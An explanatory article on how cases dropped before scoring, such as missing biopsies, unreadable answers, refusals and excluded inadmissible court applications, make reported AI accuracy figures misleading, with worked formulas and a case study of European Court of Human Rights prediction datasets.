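# How upstream filtering of test cases inflates reported AI performance

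## How test cases drop out before scoring

Researchers and companies usually report an AI system's performance as one number, most often the percentage of test cases it gets right. That percentage covers only the scored cases. Some cases drop out before scoring, for example because nobody knows the right answer, a photograph is too blurred to use, or the system declines to reply. The percentage can be correct for the scored cases and still mislead a reader who assumes it covers all of them.

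In a hypothetical test, a hospital has 100 photographs of moles and an AI model that identifies which moles are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Twenty photographs drop out before scoring, and the model gets 72 of the other 80 right. The hospital can report an accuracy of either 90% (72 of 80) or 72% (72 of 100). A reader who wants to know how far to trust an answer, once the model has given one, needs the 90%. Someone planning a clinic around the model probably cares more about how often a photograph leads to a correct answer at all, which is 72% of the time.

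### The basic terms

An *eligible case* is one the system would encounter in the use that readers take the score to describe. If the hospital presents its result as the accuracy for patients at its skin clinic, every patient who comes to that clinic with a suspicious mole is eligible, even if the photograph is blurred. A *filter* is any step that removes cases before scoring, whoever applies it. *Coverage* is the share of eligible cases that reach scoring, which was 80% in the hospital's test. The 90% is a *conditional score*, which measures performance only on the cases that reached scoring. The 72% is an *end-to-end score*, which measures performance over all eligible cases, with a stated rule for those that dropped out.

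Machine-learning researchers tend to use "coverage" more narrowly, for the share of examples on which a system makes a prediction, as in *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026). But patients who never had a biopsy are missing from the score, as are those the model declined to judge, so it makes sense to count both losses. Medical researchers have their own terms for the same quantities. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) uses "test yield" for coverage and "effectiveness" for the share of all results that are correct. In its example, a CT scan for bladder cancer gave an unclear result in 15% of patients. Accuracy was 99% when those patients were excluded, but effectiveness, which includes them, was 84%.

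An end-to-end score means little without its *fallback rule*, which is what happens to a filtered case in use, or how the evaluator counts it. The hospital's 72% uses the harshest rule, which counts all 20 missing cases as wrong. Suppose a dermatologist takes over those 20 patients and diagnoses 15 of them correctly. The clinic then gets 87 of 100 right, but that figure measures the clinic's accuracy rather than the model's. It also assumes that the dermatologist works as well after the model abstains as she would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of assumption on 259 clinicians. Hiding the AI's doubtful predictions undid part of the damage that wrong ones caused, but it increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there.

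Accuracy also combines two kinds of success that matter differently to patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual melanomas that the model detects, and *specificity* is the share of harmless moles that it correctly clears. Suppose the 80 scored photographs include 20 melanomas, of which the model detects 16, and 60 harmless moles, of which it clears 56. Sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 93%. If four of the patients who dropped out also had melanoma, the model detected only 16 of the clinic's 24 melanomas, or 67%, which can't be inferred from the 90% accuracy figure.

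### Where the cases go

The hospital's 100 photographs thin out as follows.

| Stage | Who removes the case | Photographs lost | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting cases | Whoever builds or supplies the test set | Unknown | 100 |
| Establishing the right answer | Doctors who order no biopsy | 6 | 94 |
| Checking the input | The evaluator, or a quality check in the product | 5 | 89 |
| Getting an answer | The model, or the company that serves it | 4 | 85 |
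| Reading the answer | The scoring software | 3 | 82 |
| Applying the metric | The evaluator | 2 | 80 |

Nobody knows how many cases are lost at collection, because the loss happens before anyone starts counting. The clinic may see only patients referred by a family doctor, in which case the moles that the doctor dismissed are never photographed. Their absence doesn't matter if the score describes only the clinic's patients, but it is a large omission if an app maker quotes the same score for anybody with a phone.

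The makers of a public benchmark choose its cases, and the people who run it may have to choose again. SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has 47,910 questions by its makers' count. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 661 of them, because the makers had released only 3,000 and most of those were not in English. The grading method also influences which cases are chosen. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a decision to grade automatically creates pressure towards tasks that a machine can easily score. The Network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

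People with no part in the evaluation often determine whether a case has a known right answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether that defendant would have come back to court, so there is no outcome to check against the prediction of a tool that forecasts missed court dates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

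Dropping test cases can do worse than shrink the sample. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained models on heart recordings to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. They measured how well the models ranked high-risk patients above low-risk ones, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination, but 0.38 to 0.48 among those not tested. These scores do not measure quite the same thing, because the researchers had to use a major cardiac event within 30 days as a stand-in outcome for the untested patients. However, a stand-in that was merely noisy would pull the scores towards 0.5, not below it.

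Test cases can also drop out because the input is of poor quality. Some bad inputs are accidents, and dropping them reduces coverage but probably doesn't bias the result. Others are related to the patient's condition. Shinkins and colleagues cite an ultrasound study in which the weight of a heart valve, which reflects calcium build-up, was related to whether doctors could interpret the image. Excluding unreadable images from such a study would disproportionately exclude a particular kind of patient.

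From this point on, the AI system can remove cases itself. The most visible way is a *refusal*, in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. The company that serves the model can also block a prompt before the model sees it. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, the provider's content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through.

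Scoring software has to extract an answer from the model's response. If it can't, the response is a *parse failure*, which the evaluator either counts as wrong or excludes from the score. On one cybersecurity task that Berriche and colleagues audited, the software could extract answers from only two of 1,000 responses by Google's Gemma-4. Both were correct, so the model scored 100% under the benchmark's rule, which excludes parse failures, but 0.2% over all 1,000 questions.

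Even a readable answer may drop out because the scoring formula has no place for it. The hospital loses its last two cases this way, because the replies were "uncertain", which is neither right nor wrong. Tests of model behaviour can deliberately set a similar condition, such as counting a false statement as dishonest only if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the truth.

### Faulty items, unintended uses and failures

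A case may drop out because the test item is faulty, because the case lies outside the system's intended use, or because the system failed on it. The stage at which it dropped out does not establish whether it should have been excluded. Only a failure on a valid case within the intended use clearly counts against the system.

Evaluators are right to remove questions with wrong reference answers, because such questions measure nothing useful, but the way they find them can inflate scores. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which physicists excluded flawed benchmark questions. One set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on it rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Each exclusion may well be justified. But for that set, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been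 marked incorrect, so flawed questions that the model happened to pass stayed in, and the review could hardly lower its score.

Sometimes a test case fails because of the testing software, even though the question is sound. Under the *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, an unreadable answer from the model under test counts as incorrect. If a second model does the grading and its verdict is unreadable, the case is excluded from the score instead. That distinction seems sensible, but the source of a failure is not always easy to identify. The official settings of RedSage-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, cut a model off at its first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its preliminary reasoning, before any answer, so a log of the run would have shown only an empty response. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish,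 its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

Whether a case lies outside the intended use depends on who the user is. The hospital can fairly leave out its five blurred photographs if a nurse takes the pictures and can retake any that blur, because the model will never have to judge a blurred one. If patients send in pictures from home at night, the model will have to judge blurred ones, and its failures on them should count. The same distinction applies to the blocked puzzles in *EnigmaForge*. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can solve the puzzles may set the blocked attempts aside, but they matter to a paying customer, who gets 14 answers out of 600.

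The six patients without a biopsy are harder to classify. The hospital cannot score them, which makes them similar to the faulty items. But they are ordinary patients, and the clinic will see more like them next week.

Evaluations differ in whether they count a failed response as wrong or leave it out of the score. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, even though a manual check traced them to problems in the models' output, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. Excluding them is difficult to defend if the figures are supposed to describe what a user would get.

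A single benchmark can lose results for several of these reasons. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian clinical policy, has 38 results without a score out of 7,952. Twenty-eight come from one faulty question that gave the models an outdated clause. Six are unreadable replies, and four are timeouts or rejected requests at the provider. Counting the unreadable replies that affect the main score as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. The larger exclusion is of whole models. Gemma 4 31B is missing from the ranking because every request to it failed, and so is Qwen 3.8 27B, which returned 67 empty replies out of 284.

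Scores can also be too high for reasons other than filtering. A model may have trained on the test, which OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), likens to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. Or the input may contain the answer. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises the practice of "predicting" court verdicts from the text of judgments that state the verdict. Both problems can occur even when every case is scored, so 100% coverage does not rule them out.

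## The arithmetic of excluded cases

The hospital's two accuracy figures, 90% and 72%, differ by 18 percentage points because of 20 missing photographs. A short formula connects them. Write *c* for coverage, *A* for the conditional score and *v* for the score that the fallback rule gives to excluded cases. Scored cases make up a share *c* of the total and earn *A* on average. Excluded cases make up the other 1 − *c* and earn *v*, so:

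end-to-end score = *c*·*A* + (1 − *c*)·*v*

In the hospital's test, *c* is 0.8 and *A* is 0.9. Counting the missing photographs as wrong sets *v* to 0 and gives the 72%, while handing those patients to the dermatologist sets *v* to 0.75 and gives 87%. Subtracting the end-to-end score from *A* leaves the gap between the two figures:

gap = (1 − *c*)·(*A* − *v*)

A filter that removes 2% of cases can therefore change an accuracy figure by at most two points, while one that removes 40% can change it a lot, unless the fallback does about as well as the system. When cases drop out for several reasons, each reason can have its own fallback score, and (1 − *c*)·*v* becomes a sum over the reasons.

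### What the gap consists of

Suppose the hospital later obtains a biopsy, a sharp photograph and a readable answer for all 20 missing patients, and the model turns out to be right about 10 of them. Write *u* for this score, the one that excluded cases would have earned if somebody had scored them. Here it is 0.5, and it splits the gap in two:

selection effect = (1 − *c*)·(*A* − *u*)

non-delivery = (1 − *c*)·(*u* − *v*)

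With missing cases counted as wrong, the selection effect is 8 points and non-delivery is 10. Retaking photographs and repairing the software that reads the answers could recover the 10 points, but the other 8 will remain until the model gets better at the kind of case that tends to drop out. If the dermatologist takes over the missing cases instead, non-delivery becomes −5 points, because she does better on those patients than the model would have done. The selection effect is still 8 points, so the gap shrinks to 3.

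How easily anyone can measure *u* depends on the filter. When a testing program cut Qwen3.6 off before it had answered, researchers could rerun the test and let it finish. In *EnigmaForge*, a provider's content filter blocked some of the puzzles, and nobody outside that company can rerun them without the filter. For a patient without a biopsy, the model may well have given an answer, but there is no diagnosis to check it against.

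Filtering can also lower a score. If a clinic sends only doubtful moles for biopsy, the obviously harmless ones drop out, and the model would have cleared nearly all of them. Its conditional score is lower than its score on all patients would be. The same happens when a benchmark's makers delete questions that every model answers correctly. A good enough fallback can also raise the end-to-end score above the conditional one. If the dermatologist had diagnosed 19 of the 20 patients correctly, the clinic would have reached 91%, compared with the model's 90%.

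### Small losses and reversed rankings

Losses that look tolerable at each stage can compound into a large one. Suppose 95% of photographs pass a sharpness check, the model answers 90% of those, and the software can read 85% of the answers. Coverage is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 73%. If the model is right on 90% of the remaining cases and every lost case counts as a failure, the end-to-end score is 65%, although each individual rate is at least 85%.

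Multiplying the rates works because each rate is a share of the cases that passed the previous stage. If the evaluator had tested each stage separately on the full set of photographs, the same three rates could mean coverage anywhere from 70%, if no photograph failed more than one stage, to 85%, if the same photographs kept failing.

Differences in coverage can also reverse a ranking. A selective model might answer 60% of cases and get 95% of those right, while a broad model answers 98% and gets 80% of those right. A leaderboard that scores only answered cases would put the selective model 15 points ahead. If unanswered cases counted as wrong, the selective model would score 57% and the broad model 78.4%.

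That reversal depends on the fallback rule. If a specialist handles the unanswered cases and gets 75% of them right, regardless of which model left them, the selective model's total rises to 87% and the broad model's to 79.9%. The two models tie when the specialist is right about 56% of the time. The conditional ranking is therefore misleading for a user who has nobody to fall back on, but it may identify the better choice for a user with a good specialist. Even then, the user has to consider the specialist's workload, which is 40 cases in every hundred with the selective model and two with the broad model.

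### Sick and healthy patients

Sensitivity and specificity follow the same arithmetic, except that sick and healthy patients can drop out at different rates. Write *s* for the share of sick patients who reach scoring and *h* for the share of healthy ones. Let *x* be the share of excluded sick patients whom the fallback rule treats as sick, and *y* the share of excluded healthy patients whom it treats as healthy. Then:

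end-to-end sensitivity = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*)·*x*

end-to-end specificity = *h* × specificity + (1 − *h*)·*y*

Patients often care more about predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are in fact sick, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are in fact healthy. Both depend on how common the disease is. If a share *p* of eligible patients are sick, then among the scored patients:

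positive predictive value = *p*·*s*·sensitivity / [*p*·*s*·sensitivity + (1 − *p*)·*h*·(1 − specificity)]

negative predictive value = (1 − *p*)·*h*·specificity / [(1 − *p*)·*h*·specificity + *p*·*s*·(1 − sensitivity)]

For the end-to-end versions, set *s* and *h* to 1 and put in the end-to-end sensitivity and specificity.

The hospital had 24 melanoma patients, of whom 20 reached scoring, and 76 patients with harmless moles, of whom 60 did. Its results under four rules are:

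| What happens to the 20 excluded patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the figures | 80% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Treated as suspicious | 83% | 74% | 50% | 93% |
| Treated as harmless | 67% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| Counted as errors | 67% | 74% | 44% | 88% |

Treating everyone without a result as suspicious protects sensitivity, but half of the patients whom the clinic calls back have nothing wrong with them. The bladder-cancer scans that Shinkins and colleagues use as an example show a similar pattern. With the unclear scans excluded, the positive predictive value was 99% and specificity was 100%. Counting those scans as positive, which is realistic because the patients would still need an invasive examination, lowered these figures to 58% and 83%, while sensitivity and negative predictive value barely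 changed. Researchers have had a way to keep patients with unclear results in the results table since 1987, when *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* proposed expanding the table from the usual four cells to six.

Unequal coverage distorts predictive values even if the model performs equally well on the patients who drop out. Suppose the hospital's model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 93%, is used at a clinic where 24% of patients have melanoma. If sick and healthy patients drop out at the same rate, the positive predictive value is 78%. If doctors instead biopsy 90% of the patients with melanoma and only 30% of the rest, nearly half of the scored patients have melanoma. The positive predictive value then rises to 92%, and the negative predictive value falls from 94% to 83%. For the clinic's patients as a whole, the positive predictive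 value is still 78%.

### When nobody can score the missing cases

An evaluator who knows nothing about the excluded cases can still bound the model's score over all eligible cases. The model might have got every excluded case wrong or every one right, so the score lies between *c*·*A* and *c*·*A* + (1 − *c*). For the hospital, that is between 72% and 92%. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind for randomised experiments with missing data. The bounds hold regardless of why the data are missing, but narrowing them requires an assumption about the reason.

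The width of the range equals the share of cases that are missing, so the bounds are useful when coverage is high and close to useless when it is low. The broad model would score between 78.4% and 80.4% if it had to answer everything. The selective model would score between 57% and 97%, so we can't tell from the scored cases alone which model is better. Bounds on sensitivity can be even wider, because any number of the excluded patients may be sick. If the hospital didn't know how many of its 20 missing patients had melanoma, the model's sensitivity could be anything from 40% to 90%.

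Narrower limits require an assumption about why cases dropped out. Statisticians classify the possible reasons with a scheme that goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Its terms are awkward, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that people have used the central term, "missing at random", inconsistently ever since.

The most convenient possibility is that cases drop out by chance, as when a faulty memory card loses every tenth photograph. Statisticians call this *missing completely at random*. Apart from sampling error, *u* then equals *A*, so there is no selection effect and the conditional score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on all cases. Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain in *Missing data* that such an estimate is less precise but not biased.

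The reason cases are excluded can matter more than how many are. Carpenter and Smuk describe a study of whether sharing a bed with a baby raises the risk of sudden infant death, in which about 60% of the data lacked information on alcohol and drug use. Dropping the incomplete records was still defensible because three of the five studies that supplied the data had never collected that information, whether or not a particular baby had died, and the analysis allowed for differences between the studies.

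In other tests, recorded information explains who dropped out. Imagine a second clinic with 100 patients, 20 of whom have melanoma. Its model flags 16 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 harmless moles, so its true sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. Doctors biopsy all 24 flagged patients but only a random quarter of the 76 the model cleared. Those 19 patients have one of the four missed melanomas and 18 harmless moles. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity appears to be 94% (16 of 17) and specificity 69% (18 of 26). Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, write that it usually makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low. In this example, measured overall accuracy also falls, from 88% to 79%.

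The clinic can correct these figures because it knows which patients the model cleared and that one in four of them had a biopsy. Counting each of the 19 biopsied patients in this group four times recovers the four missed melanomas and the 72 harmless moles. Statisticians call this situation *missing at random*, which is confusing because the biopsies are far from random overall. They are random only among patients who received the same verdict from the model.

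The repair fails if exclusion depends on the outcome in a way that no record explains. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. Suppose the doctors choose which cleared patients to biopsy by the feel of the mole and don't record it. Their 19 biopsies might then catch three of the four missed melanomas. Counting each biopsied patient four times would turn those three into 12 and put sensitivity at 57%, further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 84%. The same problem arises when a model abstains mostly where it would have been wrong and the evaluator sees only its answers.

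An evaluator can't tell from the data which of these situations applies. A statistical check may show, for example, that blurred photographs come mainly from older patients, but not whether they would have been harder to diagnose than clear ones from patients of the same age. Carpenter and Smuk therefore recommend repeating the analysis under different plausible assumptions. If the hospital thinks its model would have got between 30% and 70% of the missing cases right, the model's accuracy over all patients would lie between 78% and 86%. That range is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing 30% and 70%, which have to come from knowing how the photographs went missing.

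Counting all missing results as positive, or all as negative, doesn't avoid the problem either. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work in which such rules produced substantially biased estimates of accuracy. A rule like this makes sense as a description of what will happen to the patients, but it is a poor guess at what the test would have found.

### Systems that choose when to answer

Some systems are designed to withhold an answer when their confidence is low, which machine-learning researchers call selective prediction or classification with a reject option. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gave the best rule for rejecting a case and showed how errors trade off against rejections.

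*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates Chow's model, in which a system incurs losses for its errors on the cases it answers and a fixed loss for each case it rejects. This is the end-to-end formula with losses in place of scores. The best policy is to reject a case whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from rejecting. In terms of accuracy, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than *v*. If rejected cases go to a dermatologist who is right 75% of the time, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If an unanswered case scores zero, as in a factual quiz that marks blanks as wrong, the model should always guess.

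It can be hard to assign a penalty to a rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The alternative to setting a penalty is to report both coverage and the error rate on answered cases, called *risk*. Neither number is informative alone. For example, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a system can achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. A designer can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which rejects the cases with the highest expected loss.

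Most such systems give each answer a confidence score and withhold answers that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, and plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured several points on such a curve for a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. The network is old, but the arithmetic still applies. The last two columns below show the measured coverage multiplied by the accuracy and by the error rate.

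| Highest error rate allowed | Coverage | Accuracy on answered images | Right answers, share of all images | Wrong answers, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 99.1% | 77.8% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 98.5% | 83.4% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 97.4% | 87.3% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 6.5% |

The strictest setting raises accuracy from 93.5% to 99.1%, but it withholds about 21 of every 100 images, roughly 16 of which the network would have labelled correctly. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong label does. Because the network produces a label for every image, including the withheld ones, *u* can be calculated, and it is about 73%. The selection effect at any point on the curve is the accuracy at that point minus the accuracy at full coverage, which is 5.6 points at the strictest setting.

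A curve can also show that an abstention rule is bad. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures of a network's confidence: its highest output score, and how much its output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the output score and more than 20% with the variation measure. A more accurate model is also not necessarily better at abstaining when it would be wrong. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested models that classify the outcomes of human rights cases and found that larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident.

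Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which averages the error rate on answered cases over all levels of coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this average gives too much weight to the errors a system makes when most confident. They propose instead averaging wrong answers as a share of all cases, the quantity in the table's last column. This substantially changed the rankings on five of the six data sets they tested.

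An evaluator can fairly judge a system that abstains on some cases if the rule for abstaining is fixed before the test and uses only information available to the system when it has to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose their thresholds on one half of the available test images and measured the results on the other half. Anyone can apply such a rule to new patients and expect similar coverage and accuracy if those patients resemble the ones in the test.

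Dropping cases after seeing the results can inflate reported accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 cases right, and the evaluator then discards 30 as unsuitable, 27 of which the model had got wrong. The reported accuracy rises from 60% to 81% (57 of 70). Even if some of those exclusions are justified, the reader can't see how accuracy changes with the number of cases excluded, and has no rule for recognising an unsuitable case before its outcome is known. Choosing the threshold for excluding cases that looks best on the test data is a milder version of the same problem.

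Even a complete risk–coverage curve covers only the cases in the test set. Santosh and colleagues used case descriptions from European Court of Human Rights judgments, so full coverage on their curve leaves out every application that never led to a judgment.

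## Court applications that never reach a judgment

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints, called applications, that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as a fair trial and freedom from torture. For a decade, researchers have tested whether a model can tell from the facts of a case how the Court ruled. They mostly use the text of published judgments, but most applications never reach a judgment.

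### How the Court handles an application

Individuals make nearly all the applications. Staff first check whether the file is complete. In 2025 they closed about 8,300 files at this stage, according to the ECHR's *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), mostly because the application lacked something the rules require. The rest go to a single judge, a Committee of three judges or a larger Chamber. The single judge gets the applications that look likely to fail and can reject them without having to give reasons, and the applicant cannot appeal. If an application looks stronger, the Court usually notifies the government concerned, which it calls "communicating" the case. A Committee or Chamber may still reject the application. Otherwise it rules on the merits, deciding whether the state violated the Convention.

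An application is *inadmissible* if it fails the conditions for the Court to examine its merits. For example, the applicant may have missed the deadline or may not have taken the complaint through the national courts first. Someone beaten by police in custody can lose this way without any judge deciding whether the beating violated the Convention. The Court can also declare a complaint inadmissible on its substance, as "manifestly ill-founded", which is closer to a finding of no violation but comes without a full examination.

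The Court can also strike an application out of its list, for example because the applicant has settled with the government. The outcomes in 2025 were:

| What happened to the application | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge rejected it or struck it out | 27,488 | 71% |
| A larger panel rejected it or struck it out | 2,826 | 7% |
| The Court struck it out after a settlement or a government declaration | 1,248 | 3% |
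| The Court gave a judgment | 7,011 | 18% |
| Total decided | 38,573 | 100% |

The first three rows total 31,562 applications that the Court declared inadmissible or struck out. The 7,011 applications in the fourth row led to only 914 judgments, because one judgment can cover many similar applications. The Court found at least one violation in 816 of the 914, according to *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (Council of Europe, 2026).

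A program that always answers "violation" would therefore be right on 89% of the judgments but on at most 18% of all decided applications, and the 18% assumes that every application that reached a judgment succeeded. A program that always answers "no violation" would be right on 11% of the judgments and at least 82% of the applications. Neither program uses the facts or the law, so an accuracy figure for this court means little unless the reader knows which cases it covers.

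The two percentages also measure different things. The 622 judgments by three-judge Committees covered 5,985 applications, almost ten each, but each judgment appears only once in a dataset of judgments. The share of applications covered can therefore change a lot while the number of judgments changes much less. By the ECHR's counts, judgments settled about 5% of decided applications in 2020 and 29% in 2024, when the Court disposed of thousands of applications against Russia in groups. The number of judgments rose from 871 to 1,102 between those years.

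### What the datasets kept

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict the Court's rulings from text. It used 584 cases about freedom from torture, the right to a fair trial, or the right to respect for private and family life. The researchers removed the part of each judgment that announces the result, then trained a model to predict the outcome from the words and topics in the rest. The model was right 79% of the time on average.

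They disclosed this filter. For 2015 they counted roughly 83,700 applications that the Court had rejected or struck out, against 891 judgments on the merits, and noted that they could not analyse the rejected ones because the texts were missing. Most single-judge rejections still do not appear in HUDOC, the Court's public database, so outside researchers cannot test a model on them.

Aletras and colleagues also applied a second filter. To get equal numbers of violations and non-violations, they kept every case in the smaller group and drew the same number at random from the larger one. Guessing is right half the time on such a set, so 79% accuracy is a real improvement. But suppose the model is right on 79% of cases in each group, and someone uses it on a year like 2025, when 89% of judgments found a violation. Its accuracy is still 79%, which is ten points worse than always answering "violation".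 Its predictions of a violation are right 97% of the time, but its predictions of no violation are right only 31% of the time. Anyone who knows the true proportions can do this conversion because the cases were dropped at random, but no such conversion exists for the admissibility filter.

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, released a much larger set of about 11,500 cases from HUDOC. A case counted as positive if the Court found any violation and as negative otherwise. They trained their models on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and tested them on 2,998 later cases, 66% of which were positive.

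Performance was measured with the F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so a model cannot score well by ignoring the rarer one. Always answering "violation" gives a macro-F1 of 39.7 out of 100 on this test. The best model, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long documents, reached 82.0.

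In most of the negative cases, however, the Court had not cleared the state. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) counted these cases again in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. Of the 1,024 "non-violations" in the test set, 382 were real findings of no violation, 631 were inadmissible and five were partly inadmissible. In the training set, only 652 of 3,549 were real. Without the wrongly labelled cases, a baseline that always answers "violation" would be right on about 84% of the test set, compared with 66% originally.

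The Court found no violation in any of the inadmissible cases, so the 2019 label "negative" is accurate as a record of whether the applicant won. But a reader is likely to take "non-violation" to mean that the state respected the applicant's rights, and the label is wrong in that sense. The set is also a poor sample for studying whether applicants win, because it has only the published rejections and hardly any of the single-judge decisions that make up most rejections.

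### How the inadmissible cases raised scores

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that putting excluded cases back into the test gave the models a shortcut in this dataset, even though doing so seems like the obvious remedy for filtering.

The models are given only the section of each document headed "Facts". In inadmissible cases, this section almost always opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, whereas in admitted cases those details appear in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore occurs in 68% of the training texts labelled "non-violation" but only 17% of those labelled "violation". Paragraph numbers also give away the label, because the earlier section raises the average first paragraph number in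 the facts of admitted cases to about 6, compared with about 2 for the "non-violation" class.

The recount lets us calculate how well a program could score using only this shortcut. The program would answer "no violation" when it recognised an inadmissible case by its opening, and "violation" otherwise. If it recognised all 631 inadmissible cases in the test set, it would be right on 87% of the test cases, despite getting all 382 real non-violations wrong. Its macro-F1 would be 83.6, slightly above the 82.0 of the best published model. Its average precision and recall would be 91.7 and 80.8, compared with 90.4 and 79.3 for the published model.

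That resemblance doesn't prove that the published models worked this way, and the experimental evidence is mixed. When Santosh and colleagues inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, trained models changed their answer. A model trained on the original texts scored about 81, but only 51 when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts. But a model trained without paragraph numbers scored 83, and another trained to disregard the telltale words, text length and the country concerned still scored 81.5.

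So the models did not need those particular clues. They may have learned something about the merits or found subtler signs of inadmissibility, since the test set still mixed inadmissible cases with real non-violations. Reporting accuracy separately for the 382 real non-violations would be a simple way to find out.

### Cleaner labels and a narrower question

Later datasets avoid the problem by leaving out inadmissible cases. The best known is part of *LexGLUE*, a collection of legal tests by Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021). The dataset has about 11,000 admissible human rights cases, and the model has to name which of ten articles of the Convention the state violated. The labels are much better. When Namazov and colleagues recounted an earlier release of the data LexGLUE draws on, they found that 132 of the 135 non-violations in the test set were real.

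Some easy predictions remain even after inadmissible cases are removed. In LexGLUE, a model gets credit for not naming articles that the applicant never invoked. Santosh and colleagues gave a model the list of invoked articles and asked which of them the state had violated. Its macro-F1 was 68 under the usual scoring, but fell to 59 when they counted as negatives only the invoked articles on which the Court had found no violation. Keeping easy negatives can therefore inflate a score for this task, as can removing cases.

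Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset from HUDOC as it stood in December 2025. They dropped inadmissible applications, reasoning that nobody can say whether these involved a violation. For similar reasons, they dropped cases that the Court had struck out, cases outside its jurisdiction, and cases where it had fully or partly accepted a government's preliminary objection. They also dropped cases where the Court found that a state had violated an article in one respect but not in another.

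That left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiment used all 1,573 cases without a violation and an equal number with one, chosen to keep a similar mix of articles and dates. The model had an F1 score of 0.77.

That figure is lower than the 82.0 from 2019, but the newer model isn't necessarily worse. The older test had twice as many positive cases as negative ones, and most of its negatives were inadmissible cases with a recognisable opening. The newer test probably better measures whether a model can separate violations from real non-violations. It doesn't test whether a model would notice that an application is going to fail before anyone considers whether there was a violation.

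### Facts written after the decision

This research has a second flaw, which can look like a filtering problem. It relies on the facts section of the judgment, which a lawyer who wants a forecast doesn't have. The Court's staff draft that section as the case goes on and finalise it only after the Court has decided, so it contains the facts that turned out to matter, in wording that may fit the result.

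Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed 171 papers that aimed to predict the decisions of courts around the world. Only 12 papers, about 7%, clearly used data suitable for this purpose, and they reported scores between 56% and 79%. Among the rest, accuracies above 90% were common, and one paper reported 98% for the Strasbourg court.

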